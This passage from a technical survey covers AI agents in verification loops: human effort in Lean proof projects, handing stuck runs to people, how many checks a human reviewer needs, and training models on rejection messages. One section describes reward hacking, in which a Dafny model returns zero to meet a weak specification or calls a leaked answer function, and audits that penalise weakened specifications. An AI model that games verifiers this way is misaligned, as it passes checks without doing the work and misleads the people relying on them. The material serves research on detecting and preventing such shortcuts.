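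The log should also record the type of each intervention and the expertise it required. Types include permission to continue, coordination, missing facts, a new strategy, a correction to the specification, and a direct edit. In the CompCert port, 88.8% of the 1,071 human interactions concerned workflow and coordination, and only three supplied technical direction. Better scheduling software might therefore have saved that expert more effort than a better prover would have.

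How long an agent works alone is a weaker measure, because the time is useful only if it leads to output worth keeping. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that an agent formalising economics papers can now work overnight or all day without feedback. In one case, though, the agent built large sections of unnecessary proof because it hadn't noticed that the paper's assumptions ruled out a zero denominator.

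### When the person supplies the answer

When a person steers the model to the answer, as in the Clever Hans effect, Kambhampati credits the person. He also questions how useful such a system is when the person prompting it cannot check the answer, which is often when a user most needs help.

A person who gives no hints can still contribute to the answer by recognising when it is correct. In the 100 runs where GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, someone who typed only "try again" and stopped at the first legal colouring could have raised the score from 1 to about 40.

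At other times, people help by rewriting the instructions. One proof in *AI4SLT* took four versions. The first suggested an argument based on Fatou's lemma, but the available form of the lemma requires a nonnegative function, and the function in the proof, *t* log *t*, is negative between 0 and 1. The second version listed useful lemmas and the third separated out part of the proof, but the agent still failed. The fourth explained how to shift the function to avoid negative values, and the agent succeeded on its first attempt.

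*AI4SLT* presents this as a productive collaboration in which each failure showed what the person had left implicit. That description is fair, but the person also supplied the key step. Someone who only wants the theorem can ignore where that step came from, because Lean checks the proof either way, but a team that plans to run the agent without such an expert needs to know.

A builder can test for this kind of help by saving the state of a stuck run before anyone intervenes, then continuing several copies of it under different conditions.

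| What the model receives | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| "Try again" | The effect of extra attempts |
| The verifier's automatic message | The effect of the verifier's feedback |
| A message from a person who sees the verifier's findings but not the answer | Human skill in explaining the failure |
| A message from a person who knows the answer | The same skill, plus knowledge of the answer |

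All the copies need the same budget, and a program has to decide when each one stops, because a person making that decision may still help by recognising a correct answer. If success rises sharply only in the last condition, the person is probably supplying part of the solution.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a formalisation agent called Archon completed the remaining proofs in 2 hours 12 minutes with human guidance and in 3 hours 43 minutes without it. The guidance seems to have saved about an hour and a half of running time, but with one run of each kind, the difference could be chance. The value of the guidance also depends on how long the person spent giving it.

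### Human effort in large proof projects

The CompCert port shows that agents may need little technical help when they work from an existing formalization. One expert directed them for about six weeks, averaging roughly 25 interactions a day. The original contained the definitions, theorems and proofs, so the agents had to rebuild a known argument in Lean. This was still difficult, and the agents proposed and implemented solutions to problems such as how to represent infinite sequences of events.

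Formalizing the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, took more help from mathematicians. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) started from a book, and Lean's main library lacked much of the geometry the project needed. Mathematicians found a missing argument in one estimate and a missing assumption about whether two loops could be joined. They also reviewed the statements of about 90 intermediate results before or while agents proved them.

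After a restart in September, the team completed the main phase in just over two weeks, and the final proof depends on about 2.8 million lines of Lean. The reported cost of $25,000 covers subscriptions and servers but not the work of three engineers and a group of mathematicians, who had been preparing since May. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the speed to the milestones. The restart also drew on that preparation and probably on newer models, so the effect of the milestones alone is uncertain.

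Tasks with similar computing costs can require different amounts of human effort. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent translated two paper proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle, one written by human experts and the other by an AI system. The translations were similar in length and computing cost, but the AI-written proof needed more human feedback and more rounds of review. Reviewers mainly checked whether the formal statements and definitions matched the paper, and the experts' more formal style made this easier.

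*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes closer collaboration. A mathematician and a Lean expert worked with an agent on a set of inequalities, giving hints and editing the proof plan. The table compares four of these projects.

| Project | What agents did | What people did | Measure of human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical learning theory (*AI4SLT*) | Wrote proofs for a library of about 30,000 lines | Wrote task documents and proof plans, and corrected false statements | About 500 hours |
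| Plasma theorem (Ilin) | Wrote all 10,445 lines of Lean | Steered the work and reviewed definitions | 229 prompts and about 50 hours |
| CompCert port (Wang and colleagues) | Translated and audited definitions, and proved 4,908 obligations | Organised the work and guided difficult proofs | 1,071 interactions over six weeks |
| Inequalities (*Numina-Lean-Agent*) | Wrote proofs and added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems | Gave hints and edited the plan | Less than two weeks of intermittent work |

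The first project took about 17 hours per thousand lines and the second about five, but this doesn't mean the second was more efficient, because the projects used different tools and covered different mathematics, and agents can write unnecessary code. *EconCSLib* describes its code as bloated, and the Poincaré team removed about 400,000 lines without affecting the final theorem.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a system that ran 30,000 agents for a week and wrote 130,000 lines of Lean from a graduate textbook. They estimate that this cost no more than the salaries of a team of experts doing the same work. This comparison estimates the labour the agents replaced, but not how much people still had to do.

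After Lean accepted the complete proof in Ilin's project, an expert reviewer found a definition that didn't match the intended mathematics. Any comparison of human effort should therefore include time spent on corrections after the loop has finished.

### How often people intervene at OpenAI

Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on the coding agents that the company's researchers use. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

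An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The statistic counts a task with one short reminder the same as a task with ten detailed corrections. It also covers only successful tasks. For example, if 60% of tasks succeeded and 55% of those involved an intervention, only 27% of all tasks would have succeeded without an intervention.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure, like leverage, can rise because agents do more useful work or because they take longer to do the same work. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

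### Handing a stuck run to a person

The abstention rules determine when the loop gives up, but some problems should go to a person before the budget runs out. The controller should start a handover in any of these cases:

- Several fresh drafts fail at the same point, and splitting the task doesn't help.
- The verifier returns "unknown", or two verifiers disagree.
- The specification seems to contradict itself or the user's request.
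- The next step would make a change that the system cannot undo.

Repeated failure on one statement can also mean that the statement is false. In three cases in the *AI4SLT* project, the agent kept failing and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof until a person found counterexamples to the statements. Whoever receives a stuck run should therefore check the specification before trying to repair the draft.

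The handover record should contain the best draft, its remaining failures and a short account of the attempts already made. The best draft is the one that got furthest through the checks, which may not be the last. For the patient rule that failed because of the missing attribute, the record might say:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Best draft | Lets patients read records and refuses visitors |
| Remaining failure | Ana can open Carl's record |
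| First approach | Compared names, but two patients had the same name |
| Second approach | Compared room numbers, but patients change rooms |
| Specification | Version 3, with the person who approved it |

The record groups the attempts by approach because a person can read a two-line summary faster than a transcript of ten rounds. The transcript should still be available, since the summary may be wrong.

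In the Poincaré project, most obstacles were mathematical gaps, Lean code problems, or coordination problems. Sorting them this way helped the team decide who could resolve each one. A similar scheme can determine how a correction returns to the loop.

| Obstacle | Who receives it | How the loop resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact or argument | An expert in the subject | With the new information in the prompt and a fresh draft |
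| An unsuitable schema, tool or library | An engineer | With the repaired component and the best draft |
| A wrong specification | The person who approved it | With a new approved version, after rechecking outputs that relied on the old one |
| Duplicated or conflicting work | The coordinator | With new assignments and one shared version |

The Poincaré agents were not allowed to change an agreed statement. If one seemed wrong, mathematicians reviewed it, and the coordinator recorded the correction and reopened the reviews it affected. Work on unaffected milestones continued.

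In the patient example, an engineer adds an attribute that identifies each record's owner. The person responsible for the policy approves the new schema and its test requests, and the loop resumes with a new budget. Every later draft, even one that a person helped write, has to pass all the checks, including the one with Ana and Carl. If a person overrides the verifier because it rejected a correct draft, the log should record a false rejection and someone should repair the test.

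If the same problem is likely to recur, the correction belongs in the schema, the tests or a message template, so that people don't have to fix it by hand again.

### How much a person can check

A person who approves an output is also a verifier, with error rates of their own. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study how many checks such a person would need. They adapt the idea of an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't have to trust.

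The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. For each check, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly performed check finds a fault with probability at least 1/*J*. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly. A faulty schedule then fails each check with probability at least *c*/*J*, so it passes with probability at most

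1 − *c*/*J*.

An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of this number. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a faulty schedule is then at most δ, however persuasive the model's answers are.

This can take a lot of work. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. A longer review also gives the organiser more chances to reject a correct schedule by mistake. At *c* = 0.9, the method guarantees only a 12% chance of completing even 20 checks without an error.

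Stronger checks make short reviews possible. In another of their examples, a correctly performed check misses a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check. Under these conditions, any review of two to eleven checks keeps false acceptances below 10% and rejections of true claims below 20%.

Splitting a large check into smaller ones can help if people perform the smaller ones more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix product that take the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices again gives a false-acceptance limit of 6.2%. The other method uses five randomised checks, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time if performed correctly. Its limit is 3.3%, so only this method meets a 5% target.

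That advantage depends on how demanding the work is assumed to be. Halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowers its limit to 3.4%, so both methods meet the target. No people took part in the study, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform these checks. One reason for caution is a fact-checking experiment cited in the paper, in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing errors.

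The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim, so each revised answer needs a new review. Suppose a person reviews ten wrong drafts, with a 5% chance of accepting each. If the reviews are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 40%. Keeping the total risk below 5% requires a limit of 0.5% per draft, which raises the number of checks in the schedule example from 332 to 587. The loop should therefore send a person only drafts that have passed every automatic check, and count how many drafts of the same task that person has reviewed.

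## Training models to use rejection messages

The loops described so far mostly leave the generator's weights unchanged, so a model that revises badly keeps doing so even if the verifier and its messages are good. Many models have had little practice at revising. If training rewards only a single answer to each question, the model never works from one of its own failed drafts and a list of errors, and it gets no signal about which parts of a draft to keep. In the Lean experiments by Li and Li, accurate error messages helped Qwen recover, but not enough to give repair a clear advantage over fresh attempts.

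Training can raise the repair rate α, lower the damage rate β, or make the first draft right more often, which reduces the need for a loop. A final score alone doesn't show which of these changed. Suppose 40% of first drafts are correct, an error-free verifier rejects the rest, and one revision repairs 20% of those, for a total of 52%. Doubling α to 40% raises the total to 64%, as does raising the share of correct first drafts to 55% with α unchanged.

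### Early methods, from 2024

The simplest way to train with a verifier is to have it rank answers. The model writes several answers to the same task, the verifier scores them, and the answers are paired for fine-tuning, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The model sees no rejection message and makes no second attempt, so this training mainly improves first drafts.

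*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2024) applies formal verification in this way to driving instructions. It represents the instructions as a small state machine, which a model checker tests against 15 traffic rules. Before fine-tuning, the model's instructions for a left turn were to wait for the green left-turn light, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. They broke a rule about turning without a green light, presumably because the light could change during the second wait. The fine-tuned model's instructions were to stop if the light was not green and turn if it was. These satisfied all 15 rules but no longer mentioned oncoming traffic, because no rule requires a driver to check for it on a green left-turn light.

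Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models on the loop itself with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they lead to a high reward. They used about 12,700 competitive programming problems and repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes a program, and a set of public tests checks it.
2. If a test fails, the results go into the prompt along with all earlier attempts, and the model tries again.
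3. The run ends when the public tests pass or after three attempts.
4. The final program earns a reward of 1 if it passes the public tests and a further set of private tests, and −1 otherwise. Any attempt that contains no valid code costs 0.2.

The table shows the percentage of new problems Llama 3.1 solved in three attempts, either starting from scratch each time or receiving test results between attempts.

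| Training | 8B, fresh attempts | 8B, loop | 70B, fresh attempts | 70B, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| One answer per problem | 9.9 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Up to three rounds | 9.5 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, the loop performed little better than fresh attempts, and the models often returned the same program after a rejection. Training over several rounds made the loop clearly better than fresh attempts. For the 8B model, fresh attempts became slightly worse while the loop improved, so better first drafts cannot explain the gain. The trained models also repaired far fewer programs when Gehring and colleagues replaced the test results with those from an unrelated problem, which shows that the models had learned to use the message. Imitation was not enough, as fine-tuning the 70B model on successful multi-round conversations left its score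 at 27.2%.

We can learn little about β from these results. The run ends once the public tests pass, so the model almost never has to revise a correct program during training and gets almost no practice in resisting wrong rejections. If a verifier often rejects correct work, a model trained this way might turn more correct answers into wrong ones than an untrained model would.

SCoRe, a two-stage reinforcement learning method that Kumar and colleagues published in the same year, is closer to that problem. As Gehring and colleagues describe it, the model learns to answer twice, with a request to reconsider in between but no test results, so it can replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. If the reward depends only on the second answer, a model can do well by giving its best answer first and repeating it. To raise α and lower β, a builder can add a bonus for each wrong answer that the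 revision corrects and a penalty for each correct answer that it makes wrong.

### Training on failed proofs

Proof assistants make revision data easy to produce. A training example can contain a theorem, a failed proof, Lean's error messages and a corrected proof that Lean accepts. The model learns to write the corrected proof from the other three. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) presents a family of proof models that revise their attempts using these messages. Their training also uses synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and averages several models to limit the loss of variety in their answers.

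*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version proved 88.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised mathematics problems, in 32 attempts, and 90.4% when it could also revise. Both figures come from the same trained model, so the 2.3-point difference measures the benefit of running the revision loop, not of training for it. *Gödel's Poetry* uses these models as components and splits a theorem into parts when a direct proof fails.

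Training over several rounds does not always teach a model to revise. Tan's Dafny model, which often responded to a failure by deleting most of its draft, was trained on 919 tasks. A proof on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. On held-out tasks, the share of runs that produced a verified program rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, but nearly all the logged successes came on the first attempt.

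The reward may have contributed to this. It favoured early success and gave 0.1 to programs that compiled but failed verification, which sometimes included almost empty drafts. RLEF rewards success in round three as much as success in round one. But RLEF also used over ten times as many problems, in a far more common programming language, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the reward was the cause.

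### Learning from the text of a rejection

Most reinforcement learning with a verifier uses only the verdict. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, every answer fails in about two thirds of groups. Even when only some answers fail, every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame. Several papers from 2026 try to make more use of the verifier's explanation.

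Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to locate the error within an answer. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The same model then reads the feedback and recalculates how likely it would be to write each token of its original answer. The signal for a token is

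log [ P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens) ].

This is negative where the feedback makes a token less likely, and close to zero for most of the answer. Here, the negative values are in the part that includes n. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards its probabilities after reading the feedback.

Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of a set of recent programming problems after this training and 41.2% after GRPO. Error messages accounted for only part of the gain. In a shorter comparison, the model reached 39.9% when trained with error messages alone, 42.6% with a correct solution from its other attempts, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed draft to both lowered the score to 44.5%, another sign that including failed drafts hurts performance. Training and scoring seem to have used the same 131 problems with overlapping tests, so the experiment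 is weak evidence about new problems.

The method can also run on a single hard problem, updating the model's weights after each failure instead of adding the failure to the prompt. On problems that the original model almost never solved, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as fresh sampling or an ordinary multi-round conversation.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, aim to make feedback unnecessary at run time. Llama 3.1 8B answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Their self-distillation method trains the model to give the second answer from the original question alone, making that answer more likely if it scores above the average first answer. In their feedback-modelling method, the model also learns to predict the critique. In two of three types of puzzle, reinforcement learning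 with critiques simply added to the prompt produced first answers no better than training on the verdict. Critiques worked better than only telling the model whether its answer was correct. But they came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from that stronger model's knowledge.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives feedback only on groups of answers that GRPO cannot learn from. If all eight answers to a problem fail, GPT-4o writes one critique of the group, and the model writes eight new answers with that critique in its context. If only some succeed, GRPO compares them as usual. If all succeed, training contrasts them with the earlier failures. The model updates only when the verifier has confirmed progress, so a persuasive but useless critique does not affect training.

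*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the diagnostics into a finer score. The verifier must prove separate obligations to verify a program, and the reward is the weighted share it proves. In code generation, conditions on the result have a weight of 1, and safety conditions such as array bounds have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets two of three result conditions and every safety condition therefore scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.78, compared with 0 under a pass/fail reward. A complete proof adds a bonus of 2. The model has up to 20 turns with a live verifier, and only its best submission counts, so breaking a good draft in revision does not lower the reward, and training does not directly push β down.

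| Source | Task and model | Verdict only | With explanations or diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming, Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Song and colleagues, self-distillation | Knights and Knaves puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| Song and colleagues, self-distillation | MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Average of eight maths, science and reasoning sets, Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 68.4% |
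| Ma and colleagues | Dafny code generation, Qwen models | 71.0% | 93.5% |

The first four rows show results for a single answer without feedback, and the last row shows results with a live verifier. The gains are largest on puzzles similar to the training tasks and on proofs, where a pass/fail reward gives little information.

Replications are less encouraging. When the MulFeRL team retrained Qwen3-4B with the two rival methods, Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation averaged 61.5% and feedback modelling 62.8%, against 61.2% for GRPO. With an older Qwen model, both scored slightly below GRPO. The team was comparing these methods with its own, on different tasks from the original papers, but the results suggest that the gains depend heavily on the task and the tuning. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried self-distillation on code for graphics processors and scored 26.3% with execution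 feedback and 30.4% without it. The paper attributes this to the measured speed-up, which already gives a detailed reward, so interpreting the feedback adds little.

The quality of the critique matters too. MulFeRL averaged 68.4% with critiques from GPT-4o, 65.6% with critiques from the original Qwen3-4B of its own work, and 61.3% with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is no better than with the verdict alone. A stronger teacher therefore explains only part of the gain.

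### Rewarding what the verifier wrongly accepts

A generator can exploit a gap in the specification at run time, and training makes it do so more often. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts solve a task and another 10% use a trick that the verifier wrongly accepts. Five out of six rewarded attempts then use the trick, so training reinforces it. If 5% of attempts solve the task after training and 60% use the trick, acceptance has risen from 12% to 65%. The false acceptance rate ρ0 has risen from about 10% to 63%, even though the verifier is unchanged.

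Tan saw a model learn shortcuts in an early Dafny experiment, in which the average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. One task's specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model learned to return zero. Another contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model learned to call it. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On the filtered tasks, the reward peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from shortcuts.

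To guard against tampering, Ma and colleagues use an audit that overrides the verifier. A program that weakens its specification scores at most 0, below any honest attempt, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5. The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so it can't earn credit by adding trivial ones. When the task is to write only the proof, hidden checks from a reference proof also test whether the model's intermediate statements are strong enough. These measures would not stop the program that returns zero, since it leaves the specification intact and assumes nothing, so a loop also needs a filter for weak specifications.

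New tests that weren't used in the reward show how much of a gain carries over. On tasks based on real Python projects, Ma and colleagues' training raised the share of formally verified programs from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to repair the project itself, the share of repairs that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The verifier checks a formal model of the required behaviour, so the project can still have faults even when every program is verified.

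The trained models also improved on Rust programs checked by Verus, although the training included neither Rust nor Verus. A trick that worked only on the training verifiers would probably not have transferred.

RLEF's private tests protect against a simpler shortcut, in which the model copies expected outputs from a rejection message into its program. But once these tests affect the reward, they are part of training, so the final evaluation needs problems that were not used in training.

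### Whether to train the generator

Training makes sense only after cheaper faults have been ruled out, and a labelled sample of runs can usually identify them.

| What the sample shows | What to change first |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepts many wrong outputs | The verifier or the specification |
| The generator repairs faults when a person explains them, but not from automatic messages | The message template |
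| The generator repeats its drafts or breaks correct parts despite clear messages | The generator, by training over several rounds |
| The generator almost never succeeds, even with good messages | The model, or the strategy in its prompt |

Better messages can produce large gains without training. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested two models on 50 text-based games with at most four calls per game. Compared with raw diagnostics, messages that gave the fault's location, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other. Messages without the list of alternatives did little better than raw diagnostics. Many verifiers cannot produce such a list, but where one can, a message template costs far less than a training run.

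Training the generator requires access to its weights, a verifier with a low ρ0, and many tasks that the model sometimes solves. It suits the problem Jiang and colleagues found, where models received clear feedback but failed to use it. If the generator is a commercial model with fixed weights, a builder can train the message writer instead. *More Than a Score* (2026) cites work that trains a critique model to elicit better revisions from an unchanged generator. The critique model needs the same safeguards, because it too can learn to steer drafts towards errors the verifier misses.

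After any training, the builder has to repeat the earlier measurements and include some deliberately false rejections of correct drafts. Otherwise, an increase in β will go unnoticed until the verifier makes a mistake in deployment.
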